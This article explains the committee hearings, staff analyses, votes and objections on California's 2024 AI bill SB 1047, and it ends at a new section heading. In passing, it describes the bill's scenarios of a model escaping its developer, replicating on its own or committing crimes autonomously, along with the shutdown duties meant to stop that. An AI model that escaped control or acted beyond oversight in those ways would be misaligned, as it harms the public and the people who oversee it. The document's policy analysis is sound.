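# Committee hearings and testimony on California's SB 1047 in 2024

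## What SB 1047 proposed and how a California committee examines a bill

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to test for and guard against catastrophic dangers. Its author, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, which in California means they backed it from outside the Legislature: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth organisation. Between April and early July, the bill passed three Senate committees, the full Senate and two committees of the Assembly, the lower house, and its text changed seven times on the way.

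The Assembly passed the final version on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, according to the history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law by the same author. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state.

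### The version of 20 March 2024

The Senate Judiciary Committee, which heard the bill first, worked from the version of 20 March. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a 38-page paper that committee staff wrote for the hearing, is the most convenient account of that version. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the text Wiener introduced in February, gives the statutory wording of many of the duties.

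The bill placed its main duties on developers of "covered models". A covered model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps, usually called FLOPs, for floating-point operations), or one that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks. The Judiciary staff quoted Wiener's reasoning that a model's average performance rises fairly predictably with the computing power used to train it. Observers believed that the largest existing models had used only about 10^25 operations, and safety tests on them had found warning signs but no hazardous capabilities. Wiener argued that testing became prudent beyond ten times that size. President Biden's executive order on AI used the same threshold to decide which companies had to report to the federal government. The clause about similar performance covered later models that, as training grew more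 efficient, might match a 10^26 model with far fewer operations.

What developers had to test for was a "hazardous capability". A model had one if someone could use it to cause any of these harms:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cost $500 million or more;
- losses on the same scale from something a model did by itself, if a person who did it would be committing a crime;
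- other threats to public safety of comparable severity.

The definition covered only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without access to the model. It included dangers that would emerge only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new data) or modified it in some other way. A developer therefore could not rely on a model's safe behaviour at release if a skilled outsider could remove that behaviour through further training.

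Before training began, the developer had to decide whether it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability, or come close to having one, after allowing for a margin of safety and for later modifications. The bill called a yes a "positive safety determination". In reaching it, the developer had to take account of industry best practice and of guidance from standards bodies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency. The February text made this fairly easy for unremarkable models. A developer could answer yes if the new model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model outside the bill's scope that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities, or than another model that already had a positive determination. The developer then certified its answer to the state under penalty of perjury, and most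 of the remaining duties no longer applied.

A developer that could not answer yes could still train the model if it took precautions first. It had to protect the model against misuse and theft, including theft of the weights, the learned numbers needed to run it. It had to be able to carry out a full shutdown, the "kill switch" of the later debate, which in the February text meant stopping the model, its copies and its derivatives on every computer in a person's custody or control. It also had to write a safety and security protocol, send it to the state, put senior staff in charge of following it and review it every year. The February text required the protocol to describe the conditions that would trigger a shutdown and to identify the tests and test results that would suffice to rule out a hazardous capability, in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing. If these precautions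 still left an unreasonable risk that a person, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm, the developer was not allowed to start training.

After training, the developer had to run the tests. If the results were good, it could then make the positive determination and submit its method and findings to the state. Otherwise, it could release the model only if it put reasonable safeguards against critical harm in place, set conditions for anyone building derivative models, and ensured, as far as reasonably possible, that a harmful act could be traced to the model and the user responsible. It could not train or release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

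The developer's duties continued after release. It had to reconsider its safeguards periodically and, for any model still without a positive determination, certify compliance once a year, with the certification signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. It had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The February text counted as incidents the theft or escape of model weights, sustained unsafe behaviour that no user had requested, the critical failure of controls on access or modification, and unauthorised use of a hazardous capability. A developer whose positive determination was wrong but reasonable and made in good faith counted as compliant if it reported the mistake within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements.

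Under this scheme, developers would judge the danger themselves, and the state could challenge their judgement afterwards. Wiener told the Judiciary Committee on 2 April that he had rejected both licences and advance government clearance, and that the Attorney General would sue developers who failed to test responsibly. Jess Meyers, senior counsel at the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, objected at the same hearing that developers would have to anticipate risks before anyone knew what a model could do. This is a strong criticism of the positive safety determination, since the developer of a model larger than any yet built could hardly swear before training that it posed no danger. It is a weaker criticism of the whole bill, because a developer who could not rule out danger in advance could still lawfully proceed by using the protocol, tests and safeguards. At nearly every later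 stage, people disputed how expensive and legally risky this would be.

The rest of the bill had less to do with testing:

- Operators of large computing clusters had to check the identity and business purpose of any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model, keep the records for seven years and be able to shut everything down in an emergency.
- Developers selling access to covered models, and cluster operators, had to publish uniform price schedules and refrain from unlawful discrimination between customers.
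- Developers could not prevent employees from reporting suspected violations to the Attorney General, nor retaliate against those who did.
- A new Frontier Model Division in the state Department of Technology would review developers' certifications, issue guidance, set up accreditation for outside certifiers and publish anonymised incident reports.
- The same department would hire consultants to create CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for AI research, which Wiener presented as a way to let people outside the big technology companies build large models.

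The bill defined a "large" cluster as one with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. Running at full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a little under twelve days, so the customer checks applied to facilities that could produce a covered model in a reasonable time. The Attorney General would enforce the bill and could seek court orders and penalties tied to the cost of developing the model.

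### From referral to vote

Each house of the California Legislature sends a new bill to one or more policy committees, which consider its merits within their own subject areas. A bill that would cost the state money then goes to the house's Appropriations Committee before the full house votes. SB 1047's legal and administrative provisions were broad enough to need two policy committees in each house. The Senate sent it to Judiciary and Governmental Organization, and the Assembly sent it to Privacy and Consumer Protection and then Judiciary.

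Before each hearing, the committee's staff publish an analysis that sets out existing law, lists what the bill would change, discusses its problems and reports who supports and opposes it. FastDemocracy's list of documents dates the Senate Judiciary analysis to 29 March, four days before the hearing, and the Assembly Privacy analysis to 17 June, the day before that committee's hearing. The analysis is probably the most important document for legislators. SB 1047 was item 16 on the Senate Judiciary agenda of 2 April, behind bills on home heating and hospital beds, and probably few members had studied the full text of every bill. Staff also take positions in their analyses. In June, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) that "SB 1047's requirements are not onerous",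 a claim the bill's opponents contested throughout.

The transcript of the 2 April hearing, published as CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), begins with the chair, Senator Thomas Umberg, explaining the order of testimony. After the bill's author presents it, each side has two primary witnesses, who get two minutes apiece. Other supporters and opponents may then give only their name, affiliation and position, which Umberg called "me too" testimony. Two people did so in favour of SB 1047 that day and three against it. Umberg described the bill as among the most important of the year but refused requests for more time, saying that the hearing was only the first step of a long journey and that the committee welcomed written material.

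The two minutes allowed for testimony is enough for perhaps three hundred words. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund had to stop partway through his appeal for safeguards, and Meyers's statement breaks off mid-sentence in the transcript. Most of the examination happened afterwards, when members questioned the bill's author with no time limit set by the chair. Witnesses could speak again only if the chair let them. Umberg asked Meyers to explain her claim that the bill favoured large companies over small ones. Wiener then offered to bring Calvin up to answer her, but Umberg declined, preferring to wait for proposed wording from the opponents.

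Committees change bills mainly through amendments that the author accepts as part of passing the bill. Staff and the author's office usually negotiate these before the hearing, and the result appears in the committee's analysis. On 2 April Wiener opened by accepting the committee's small amendments, which corrected a drafting error in the definition of a covered model, made the definition of AI consistent with other bills that year, and added some co-authors. Umberg then listed further problems, from the starting date to the wording on liability, and Wiener agreed to keep working on them. Such promises are not formally binding, and the only way to find out whether they were kept is to compare the later versions of the bill.

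Authors also amend their own bills between hearings. For example, the 16 April text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) changed "require" to "authorize" in its summary, so that a developer would be permitted, rather than required, to decide whether it could make a positive safety determination. The rest of the scheme depended on that decision, and the change came a week before the second committee met.

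After the questions, a member moves the bill, the author makes a closing statement, and the secretary calls the roll. A bill leaves committee if a majority of the committee's whole membership votes aye, or six of the eleven members of Senate Judiciary. Members who are out of the room can often add their votes later, because the chair may hold the roll open. If the motion succeeds, the bill moves to the next committee on its list, usually after the Legislature reprints it with the amendments.

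Appropriations committees put bills above a certain cost on a "suspense file" and later decide the whole file at a single hearing, without testimony. Placing a bill there is routine and indicates little about its merits. Many bills die at the later hearing without a recorded explanation.

### The stages and their votes

The table gives every recorded vote on SB 1047 from the first hearing to 2 July 2024. The figures come from *CA SB1047* (2024), a copy of the bill's history published by LegiScan, a legislative tracking service.

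| Date | Body | Motion | Ayes | Noes | No vote recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary | Pass as amended, to Governmental Organization | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization | Pass, to Appropriations | 11 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 May | Senate Appropriations | Place on suspense file | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations | Pass as amended, to the full Senate | 5 | 0 | 2 |
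| 21 May | Full Senate | Pass, to the Assembly | 32 | 1 | 7 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection | Pass as amended, to Assembly Judiciary | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary | Pass as amended, to Assembly Appropriations | 9 | 1 | 2 |

FastDemocracy's separate copy of the history has the same ayes and noes for every vote to pass the bill. The Assembly Privacy Committee's June analysis, an official document, confirms the most important of these at the top, the Senate vote of 32 to 1. The first line of the table lists nine ayes, but in the CalMatters transcript of 2 April the secretary announces "Eight to zero with Members missing". Umberg had left the room before the roll call, and Senator Scott Wilk, presiding in his place, left the roll open for him. The ninth aye is almost certainly Umberg's.

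LegiScan labels the members in the last column absent, but some of them were in the room. Senator Roger Niello spoke at length on 2 April. He complimented Wiener for taking on a complicated subject and said that he could not support the bill in its current form but would not vote no either, because "I haven't gotten to yes yet." He must be one of the two members without a recorded vote, since the other nine all voted aye. A bill needs ayes from a majority of all members, so an abstention hurts a bill that is short of votes as much as a no does. SB 1047 was never short of votes in these months, but the absence of noes in the spring did not mean settled agreement. Several senators voted aye while describing the bill as a starting point, and by the end of August the number of noes in the Senate had risen from one to nine.

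### What the record consists of

Each stage has up to four kinds of document: the bill text in force at the time, the staff analysis, the recording and transcript of the hearing, and the vote. These do not always refer to the same version of the bill. FastDemocracy lists twelve texts of SB 1047 between introduction and the governor's desk, ten of them amended versions. The Assembly Privacy Committee's June analysis describes the bill "as proposed to be amended", a version that the Legislature did not publish until 20 June, two days after the hearing. A criticism that was accurate in April may therefore be wrong about the June text, and some of the public argument confused the two.

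The transcripts come from Digital Democracy, a service of the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters that publishes recordings and transcripts of legislative sessions. Its page for the bill, CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), shows that the main Governmental Organization discussion on 23 April took 20 minutes, the Senate floor discussion on 21 May took 4, and the two Assembly committee discussions took 55 and 42. The transcripts are reliable enough on the substance of an exchange but unreliable on names. In the 2 April transcript, the chair, Umberg, appears once as "Chair Emberg", the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton as "Jeffrey", and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, as "Meter". Occasionally an error affects the sense, as in an exchange on shared liability where Umberg is recorded as worrying about "the congressional" when he was plainly describing the reverse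 of a case Wiener had just raised.

Speaker labels may also be wrong or missing. According to a notice on another of the site's pages, CalMatters' *Senate Floor* (2024), the list of speakers there may include names predicted by AI and leaves out people who could not be identified. One opponent of SB 1047 on 2 April gave her name at the microphone but still appears as "Unidentified Speaker". Roll calls appear only as a bracketed note with the total, so readers have to consult the separate vote records to see which members withheld their votes.

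## How Senate Judiciary staff read the bill in April 2024

The California Senate Judiciary Committee staff's analysis for the 2 April hearing evaluates SB 1047 and lists issues still to be resolved. It quotes at length from supporters' and opponents' letters, responds to some of these passages but not others, and notes where Wiener had promised further work on the wording. Staff clearly favoured the bill's aim but were more critical of its drafting. Several of their criticisms matched those of the industry groups whose larger objections they rejected.

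### The case for acting before a disaster

No AI catastrophe had happened by April 2024, so staff based the case for the bill on declarations, frameworks and forecasts. The oldest was the Asilomar Principles, 23 aspirational statements on responsible AI that researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers wrote at a meeting in Asilomar, California, in January 2017. About 1,200 experts endorsed them, including Demis Hassabis, founder of the AI company DeepMind, and the physicist Stephen Hawking. The Legislature had also endorsed them in a 2018 resolution, so staff could present concern about catastrophic AI as a position California had already taken. Staff summarised the principles in three groups and bolded one piece of advice, to "recognize that its risks are potentially catastrophic or existential".

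Several pages of federal material follow, mainly from the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Much of it has little to do with SB 1047. Four of the Blueprint's five principles concern algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice to the public and the right to reach a human being, which the bill did not address. A shorter set of principles from the advocacy group TechEquity is closer to the bill because it puts the burden on developers to show that their tools do no harm. SB 1047 also put the burden on developers, through the positive safety determination, a developer's certified finding that it could reasonably exclude a hazardous capability.

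Staff then discussed the "existential risks that many believe unfettered AI advancement poses", relying on two open letters from 2023. In one, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Signatories included the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The other, a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

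Neither organisation was neutral, since staff list the Center for AI Safety as a co-sponsor of the bill and the Future of Life Institute as a supporter. The laboratory heads' signatures carry more weight because their companies were among the few that the bill might soon regulate. The letters also addressed a larger issue than the bill did. The bill's definitions cover mass casualties, damage above $500 million and harms of similar gravity, but do not mention extinction, and it had no general pause of the kind the Future of Life Institute wanted. A member could think the extinction warning overblown and still see sense in testing a model for help with biological weapons.

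The most useful item in this part of the analysis is probably a passage from a March 2024 report by Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Scharre wanted rules in place early because AI advances faster than legislatures work, nobody can easily predict what a new system will be able to do on a specific task, and models spread quickly once they exist. He concluded that a government that waits for concrete harm will almost certainly act too late. His argument explains why a legislature might regulate models that nobody had yet built, which the open letters do not really explain. However, his second reason also supports an objection to the bill that opponents stressed. If a new model's abilities are so hard to predict, its developer will struggle to predict them too, and SB 1047 asked developers for a judgement before training began.

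### One definition of AI for dozens of bills

Staff first spent about three pages on how to define "artificial intelligence". Dozens of AI bills were before the Legislature that spring, and state law did not define the term. Staff wanted every bill to use the same definition, as the Legislature had arranged a few years earlier for "social media platform". They cited a Congressional Research Service warning that a legal definition has to be broad enough to survive changes in the technology and narrow enough that people know whether the law affects them.

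Committee staff compared five definitions of artificial intelligence, from the state privacy agency's draft regulations, a 2020 federal statute, NIST, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Union's AI Act. All describe a machine-based or engineered system that uses its inputs to produce outputs that can affect physical or virtual surroundings. The committee's version kept that core, took the words "engineered or" from NIST, and dropped the lists of sample outputs (predictions, content, recommendations, decisions) as unnecessary. It also loosened the March bill's phrase "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" to "may operate", so that a developer could not avoid coverage by arguing that it had never designed its product to be autonomous.

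Wiener accepted the change, which appears in the 8 April text. That version shows both the Senate Judiciary Committee's amendments and the March wording they replaced. It defines an "artificial intelligence model", whereas NIST, the OECD and the European Union were defining systems, meaning a model together with the software around it. The difference hardly mattered for SB 1047, because the computing threshold determined which models the bill covered. The definition mattered more in other bills that session, such as one on tools that make automated decisions about people, where it could determine whether a company had any duties.

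### Compute as a stand-in for danger

The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with similar performance, and staff stressed how high the first threshold was. They wrote that only a handful of organisations could reach it, and gave GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Google's Gemini Ultra as examples of the "frontier models" the bill was meant to cover. But all three fell below the threshold according to low-precision estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how much computing power goes into training AI models. It puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 operations, the largest Claude 3 model at 1.6 × 10^25 and Gemini Ultra at 5 × 10^25. These figures suggest that Wiener was right that nobody had crossed the threshold, but that the largest existing model was closer to a factor of two below it than the factor of ten he gave.

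A footnote in the analysis addresses a drafting error. The March text covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". Read literally, that threshold would have applied only to models trained that year, and every later model would have been judged by the vaguer performance test. Staff explained that "in 2024" was left over from earlier drafting, and Wiener agreed to delete it. The date stayed in the performance test, which compared models with one trained using more than 10^26 operations in 2024.

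An industry coalition of the California Chamber of Commerce and seven other associations criticized both tests in a letter of 26 March (CalChamber, 2024). It complained that nobody could tell what "similar performance" meant in practice and that the thresholds would be obsolete within a year. It also argued that treating size as risk made the definition both too broad and too narrow, because a small or weak model could be far more dangerous than a large, capable and responsible one.

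Staff agreed with the first complaint. They wrote that the definition lacked clarity and asked who would decide which benchmarks were "commonly used" to measure the general performance of leading models. The bill named no list of benchmarks and no body to keep one, and developers choose which benchmark results to publish. Staff did not extend the question to the easiest exemption, a positive safety determination based on scoring below a model already known to be safe, which depended on the same benchmarks. Whoever chose the benchmarks would therefore have influenced both which developers the bill covered and which could qualify for that exemption.

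By Epoch's count, nobody released a model above 10^26 operations until 2025, so a company applying the performance test would have had to compare its model with a 2024 model that nobody could examine. Wiener promised to clarify which future models the bill would cover. Staff of the California Assembly's privacy committee explained that amendments proposed in June 2024 would have let the state update the definition from 2027. The successor law, SB 53, instead excluded models below its compute threshold, according to an Assembly analysis of that bill.

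Staff included the coalition's argument that a model's size does not determine its risk, but did not reply to it. Wiener had partly conceded the point in his explanation of the threshold, which staff quoted just before. He said computing power predicts a model's average performance better than its performance on any individual task. A hazardous capability, such as useful help with making a pathogen, is an individual task or a small group of them, so the coalition was right that 10^26 operations does not measure danger. But the bill used the number only to decide which developers had to look for danger, and the developer of a large model that proved harmless would have been freed from most of the bill's duties. That developer would still have had to do some testing and paperwork, which may be tolerable for someone spending more than $100 million on training.

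The objection that the bill covered too few models is harder to answer. A company could have built a small model specifically to help hackers and had no duties under the bill. The definition of hazardous capability also counted only harms that would be significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model. If a small, uncovered model gave an attacker the same help, the large model's ability to give it arguably stopped counting too. Supporters could reply that small models are cheap and numerous, that a state cannot watch them all, and that new dangers tend to appear first in the largest models. That is a fair defence of starting with the largest models, but it does not reduce the risk from small ones.

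The coalition was roughly right about when the threshold of 10^26 operations would become outdated. Epoch AI estimates that the first model to pass it was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, eleven months after the letter. Epoch projected that about 30 notable models would be above the threshold by the start of 2027. The largest training run it knows of, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. A threshold can still be useful after developers cross it, but this one was meant to cover a handful of models rather than dozens. It would also have missed OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which Epoch puts at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, unless the performance test applied.

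The Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, asked Wiener to drop the requirement that cyberattacks or a model's autonomous crimes cause at least $500 million of damage before the underlying ability counted as hazardous. It called the figure remarkably high and said that developers could hardly assess it in preliminary testing. Testers can find out whether a model can break into a power station's control software, but they have no good way to tell whether the resulting blackout would cost $400 million or $600 million. The institute also wanted property damage to count for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for which the bill counted only mass casualties.

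Staff reproduced the request without taking a side, though they remarked on how much "potential carnage" the definition demanded. One argument for keeping the figure is that without some minimum, any model that could help with an ordinary network intrusion might have counted as having a hazardous capability, and most strong programming models would have failed the test. The clause on other threats of "comparable severity" would also have lost much of its meaning, because it measured severity against the harms listed before it. A requirement about the kind of target instead of a sum of money might have met both concerns, but nobody proposed one in the passages staff printed.

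### The catch-22 objection

The coalition argued that SB 1047 would stop anyone from training a frontier model. It read the bill as forbidding training until a developer had made a positive safety determination. But a developer needs test results to make that determination, and it has to train the model in a controlled environment before it can test it. The coalition called this "a perpetual catch-22". The argument is sound if the coalition read the bill correctly, but staff said the bill did not require the determination before training.

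Committee staff pointed out that the bill required a developer only to "determine whether it can make a positive safety determination" before training, so the answer could be no. They said it would probably usually be no, given how powerful these models were. They explained that a developer that answered no could still train the model once its precautions were in place, then test it and reconsider the question in light of the results. If the answer was still no, the developer could release the model with safeguards, provided that no unreasonable risk remained.

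Staff were right about the wording. Section 22603(a) of the 8 April text contains the word "whether", as does the March version that the coalition was criticising. The coalition's letter summarised the provision as a duty "to make" the determination, and its argument depends on that summary. The bill also gave developers one way to make the determination before training without testing the new model, which was the comparison with a weaker or already cleared model described above. This would have helped few developers at the frontier, but it shows that the drafters thought a developer could reach a positive determination before training by inference.

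Staff's answer was incomplete, though. They wrote that the bill did not require a developer to cease development and training if it could not make the determination, but paragraph (b)(9) of the same section did require this if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained despite the precautions. Staff listed that paragraph in their summary of the bill on page 5 but left it out fourteen pages later, when they explained to the coalition why training could go ahead.

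The omission probably does not revive the catch-22, because (b)(9) set a different and easier test. The positive determination required a developer to rule out the dangerous ability itself, with a margin to spare. Under (b)(9), a developer could begin training a model that might well turn out to be dangerous, as long as the chance of someone actually using it to cause a catastrophe was not unreasonable. A model in training sits on the developer's own machines behind whatever security the bill demanded, and the main risks at that stage are theft, a rogue employee and the model's own behaviour. A company can assess those before it knows exactly what the model can do.

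Paragraph (b)(9) was not explicitly limited to the training period, and it mentioned derivative models, which mostly appear after release. A cautious lawyer might have read it as requiring a forecast of the model's whole future. The narrower reading is better, because a separate paragraph banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and that ban would have been largely redundant if (b)(9) already covered release. Staff would still have served the committee better by citing (b)(9) and explaining its limits.

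A weaker form of the objection still holds. The written protocol had to give reasonable assurance either that the developer would not produce a model with a hazardous capability or that its safeguards would be enough to prevent critical harm. It also had to set the tests and the passing results before training, and to allow for experts deliberately modifying the model. Designing tests for abilities nobody has yet seen is difficult and may go wrong. But a company can attempt it, revise its work each year and be judged on it, so the requirement was not a catch-22. The remaining complaint, about uncertainty and cost, deserved its own answer.

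The claim continued after staff corrected it. The day after the hearing, CalChamber told its readers that the bill would "require frontier AI developers to make a positive safety determination before initiating training". A coalition letter of 8 May to the Senate Appropriations Committee, which SIIA (2024), a software industry association, posted on its site, used the same words. They were even less accurate by then, because the California Legislature's April revision authorised but did not require a developer to consider the question. Carelessness may not fully explain the error. Only a positive determination exempted a developer from most of the bill's duties, and companies may well have regarded it as the bill's real requirement. In June the Assembly's privacy committee removed the exemption altogether.

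### "Speculative fiction"

In a letter to the committee, the technology trade group Chamber of Progress (2024) said that the bill would force developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok" and into guarding against nightmares with "no basis in reality". The letter is dated 11 March, nine days before the version that staff were analysing, but that version still contained the provision the group quoted, under which a hazardous capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model.

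Todd O'Boyle, who signed the letter, argued that the dangers were imaginary. He also objected that the bill made a developer answer for what strangers might later do to its model, before the developer could know what the model was capable of. He thought it more sensible to regulate harmful users and applications. Someone who takes AI-assisted weapons seriously could still agree that the developer is the wrong person to regulate.

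Staff were unusually blunt about the first complaint, writing that the group's claims stood "in direct contrast" to the public statements of industry leaders and leading academics. They repeated the sentence about extinction that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed, and quoted Hinton and Bengio on SB 1047 itself. Hinton said the risks were very real and the bill took "a very sensible approach". Bengio called the bill practical and said that sufficiently capable systems could pose meaningful risks to public safety.

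Staff did not mention that both statements come from *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, the announcement Senator Scott Wiener's office published when he introduced the bill. The two scientists were endorsing the February text at Wiener's invitation, or at least in his publicity, and neither discussed whether a developer could make the required judgement before training. The announcement also cites a survey in which 73 per cent of AI researchers expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI falling into the hands of dangerous groups. Staff did not use the survey, although it would have been a better guide to opinion in the field than the views of people who chose to sign a letter.

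The statements are a strong but limited reply to "no basis in reality". It is hard to call a danger pure invention when the people building the systems describe it in public, despite commercial reasons to say otherwise. But their testimony does not show that any model could cause the harms the bill was meant to prevent, and Wiener told the committee that existing models did not yet have hazardous capabilities, only warning signs. The most careful evidence in the analysis is in the co-sponsor's statement near the end, where the Center for AI Safety quoted METR, which had run early safety tests on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. METR said that developers now had to check carefully whether systems more capable than GPT-4 and Claude could replicate on their own or cause catastrophic harm, since "it's no longer obvious that they won't be able to". This claim concerns what testers could rule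 out, which is also what the bill's central duty required developers to determine.

Staff also concluded that the companies the bill would regulate had already committed themselves to similar safeguards. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House that they would test their systems internally and externally before release, protect unreleased model weights, and let outsiders look for vulnerabilities. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told a US Senate subcommittee that his company spent more than six months evaluating and improving GPT-4 before releasing it.

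This is good evidence that testing was feasible and that the industry did not regard it as fantasy. But the promises and Altman's account mostly concern what happens between the end of training and release. They support the bill's later duties well but have little bearing on the formal judgement before training, which O'Boyle attacked as impossible. Staff in effect partly agreed with him, as they thought most developers could not make the positive determination in advance. In August, after the Assembly vote, O'Boyle was still complaining of laws based on "science fiction fantasies" in Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*.

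### What staff wanted tightened

The staff's own objections began with "covered guidance", which a developer had to incorporate before deciding whether it could clear its model, and implement if it could not. This included guidance from NIST and the new Frontier Model Division, industry best practice, practices commonly recognised by experts in universities and nonprofits, and applicable standards from standards bodies. The coalition said that no one could tell what would qualify, and that California should wait until the federal AI Safety Institute had finished its work. Wiener replied that the definition was deliberately open-ended, because the field was changing and nobody could yet name all the right rules or the organisations that would write them.

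Staff accepted his reason but still found the language "arguably overly vague". The bill made this worse by requiring developers to follow *all* covered guidance. Academic experts disagree with one another, so a developer that followed one recognised practice could have departed from another. Staff wanted concrete benchmarks and standards for prosecutors as much as for developers, because regulators and public prosecutors cannot enforce a duty that nobody can define.

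Staff were also uneasy about how often the bill relied on reasonableness. A developer had to "reasonably exclude" a possibility, allow a "reasonable margin for safety", avoid "unreasonable risk" and provide "reasonable safeguards". Courts use such standards every day in negligence cases, as staff noted, but usually to judge conduct after an injury, when they know the facts of the accident and can consult many earlier cases. There were no earlier cases for frontier models. Staff listed, but did not discuss, a partial remedy in the bill. The Frontier Model Division would draft model jury instructions for lawsuits by injured people, and these would take account of how rigorous the developer's protocol was, how it compared with those of similar developers, and whether the developer had followed it. The instructions would have made "reasonable" somewhat clearer, but only for juries judging past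 conduct.

Two provisions show how the vagueness could hurt a careful company. One protected developers that reported a good-faith mistake within 30 days of finishing training. The other withdrew protection from an *unreasonable* determination, meaning one that overlooked a reasonably foreseeable risk, and a risk was foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model had identified it by the time of release. Staff presented the two together without further comment. Suppose a company certified its determination in January, finished training in June and planned to release its model in October, and in August a rival discovered a dangerous weakness in a similar model. The January determination would become unreasonable even if the rival never published its discovery, and the period for reporting a mistake would have ended in July. The company might have learned of the weakness at the division's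 confidential meetings for developers, but nothing guaranteed it.

Staff were also dissatisfied with the checks on developers' self-assessments. The bill required developers to ensure they followed their protocols by "conducting audits, including through third parties as appropriate". This let each company choose its auditor and, in practice, decide whether it needed an outside one. The Future of Life Institute wrote that "Big Tech companies should not be grading their own homework". It proposed that the state either authorise the Frontier Model Division to audit developers or require independent audits by third parties that the division had certified. The bill already provided for the division to accredit outside certifiers, but it did not require developers to hire them.

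Staff largely agreed, and suggested that Wiener strengthen the roles of the division and the Attorney General, perhaps through audits by the government or accredited third parties. They added that independent audits might be critical because the oversight would be so technical, and that the division would need resources. The June amendments required third-party audits from 2028. SB 53 also included an audit requirement, which would have begun in 2030, but lost it before becoming law.

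Staff did not really answer some of the coalition's points. The coalition had warned that the shutdown and incident-reporting duties would discourage open-source development, because a company cannot monitor or switch off every copy of a model that anyone can download and modify. Staff mentioned open source only when listing the division's advisory committees. Their description of the kill switch probably added to the concern, because they wrote of stopping the model and all its copies "on all computers and storage devices" but left out the rest of the provision. The 8 April text limited the duty to devices within the "custody, control, or possession of a person", which is much milder, though the bill could have been clearer about which person it meant.

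The coalition also feared conflict with federal rules. Staff answered that the provisions were generally aligned with President Biden's executive order, which used the same computing threshold. They described the order as requiring companies to report on their training, security and test results. SB 1047 required companies to take certain precautions and barred them from releasing a model in some circumstances. The order and the bill therefore covered the same companies but placed different requirements on them, and the coalition was worried about that difference.

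Chamber of Progress argued that the bill favoured large existing companies because models derived from theirs were exempt from the duties that applied to newly trained models. Staff also printed Wiener's reply that the duties applied only to developers spending more than $100 million on a model and that most startups would have no new duties. His reply deals with small companies but not with the advantage for derived models. Under the April definition, even a heavily retrained copy of an existing model counted as a derivative. The Assembly narrowed this gap in June by adding a threshold for fine-tuning.

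### CalCompute and its donors

Staff were most favourable to CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster, and supplied their own evidence for it from a March 2024 *Washington Post* report. Meta was aiming to acquire 350,000 of the specialised chips used for AI, while Stanford's Natural Language Processing Group had 68. In 2022, industry produced 32 significant machine learning models and universities produced three. These figures are good evidence that academic researchers could not examine the largest models on their own equipment. Chamber of Progress commended CalCompute but opposed almost everything else in the bill.

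The bill allowed the Department of Technology to accept private donations for the cluster in addition to public money. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that the most likely donors were the large technology companies that the bill regulated, and that a project dependent on them could lead to regulatory capture, in which companies come to steer their own regulator. It asked Wiener to limit what donors could influence and to prioritize public funds where possible. Staff raised the same concern in milder terms and suggested transparency and accountability measures to keep the larger industry from co-opting the project.

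The bill already contained one safeguard that neither of them mentioned. The CalCompute section would take effect only once the Legislature had appropriated money for it in a budget act, so donors could not have started the cluster alone. But nothing in the section capped their share after that or kept them from attaching conditions. Companies could also have gained influence through the consultants who were to plan the cluster, including the process for deciding which projects could use it. Those consultants had to include representatives of "any relevant professional associations or private sector stakeholders". The 8 April amendments left both that wording and the donations clause unchanged.

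## The Senate policy hearings of April 2024

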